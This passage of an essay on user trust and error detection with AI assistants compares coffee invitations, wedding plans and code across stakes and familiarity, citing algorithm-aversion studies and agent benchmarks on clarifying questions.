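Users are more likely to find mistakes if they expect them. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online lab studies with more than 1,400 people and two online field studies with more than 56,000. If choosing a café seems more subjective than sorting a list, a user may read the invitation closely but run the code without looking at it. That would raise $d$ for everyday tasks even if both results were equally easy to judge.

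The effect depends on how people see the task. When Castelo and colleagues made a task seem more objective, people trusted the algorithm more. *Let the Machine Decide*, their summary for managers, suggests that explaining that algorithms can detect and understand human emotions may also increase their use for subjective tasks. A company could therefore use marketing to reduce complaints about its assistant without improving its output.

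A newer experiment raises doubts about how general the pattern is. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants didn't systematically favor the human answers. Attitudes may have changed since 2019, or people may mind an algorithm less when they only grade its answer than when they have to act on it.

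Expertise can also make people too critical. In experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019), people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. But professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Nearly everyone has years of practice at arranging meetings, so users may overrule a good proposal.

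Such objections would inflate the number of apparent misreadings. In the opening example, the assistant filled in fourteen details and got an average of 0.7 wrong, and the user noticed 0.63 of those errors. Suppose she also rejects 3% of the 13.3 correct choices, such as a café she would have accepted from a friend. That adds 0.4 objections per invitation, so nearly two-fifths of her complaints would be about correct choices.

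Programmers are experts too, and the nitpickers in *SWE-chat* don't seem to trust agents blindly. The research on trust therefore gives some reason to expect people to check tasks that seem subjective more closely. It gives less reason to expect that expertise alone makes people check a coffee invitation differently from code a professional requested. None of the three studies measured how many of an assistant's errors people found.

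### Stakes and familiarity

A coffee invitation and a carefully tested program differ both in how serious an error would be and in how many people could recognize it. The examples below separate these two factors.

| | An error costs little | An error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly anyone could judge the result | Coffee with Dana: a one-line request, and a wrong café is obvious | Wedding seating plan: lists of feuds and allergies, several drafts, and guests who notice mistakes immediately |
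| Judging the result takes training | Throwaway script to rename photos: a one-line request without tests, and some wrong names go unnoticed | Production system that customers rely on: written requirements, tests and reviews, and some faults that stay hidden for years |

How much a user leaves out depends largely on the stakes. A couple planning a wedding will write down which cousins can't sit together because a mistake could spoil the day, but they wouldn't do this for a dinner with two friends, even though both are social tasks that draw on the same knowledge of the family. The photo script and the coffee each get one line because a mistake in either would matter little.

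Technical work does not always have high stakes either. In 90.5% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost effort and trust, but the system suffered no irreversible damage. The stakes in many of those sessions may have been closer to those of the photo script than those of the production system.

Familiarity mainly affects which errors people notice, but it also affects what they can say beforehand, and this second effect counts against the gap reading. People who know a subject well can describe what they want if they take the trouble. One of the 16 chatbot users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said, "For coding tasks I front-load a very detailed prompt". The non-coders in *SWE-Journey* often describe only the symptoms they see and may be unsure what they need. A person without training may therefore leave more gaps in a request for a program than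 in a request for coffee, and notice fewer of the resulting mistakes.

Whether the user wants information or an action may also matter. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives agents computer tasks on behalf of many different personas. The personas left out requirements mostly when they wanted information, and less when they wanted the agent to do something. Agents rarely asked for the missing details. On the information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of all the questions agents asked, 53% were about something the user had already said.

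How often an agent guesses wrong about details the user left out seems to depend more on whether those details can be found somewhere, such as in a repository, a calendar or an old email, than on the task's stakes or familiarity. Coding agents often have an advantage here, unless the program lacks documentation and tests.

On this account, the coffee request and the photo script should contain about the same number of gaps, and an agent with equally good records for both should misread them about equally often. The user would still complain more about the coffee, because she may not notice the script's mistakes. If the camera's clock was set to another time zone, the script might put the wrong date in the name of a photo taken at half past midnight, and she may not find out until she looks for the photo years later.
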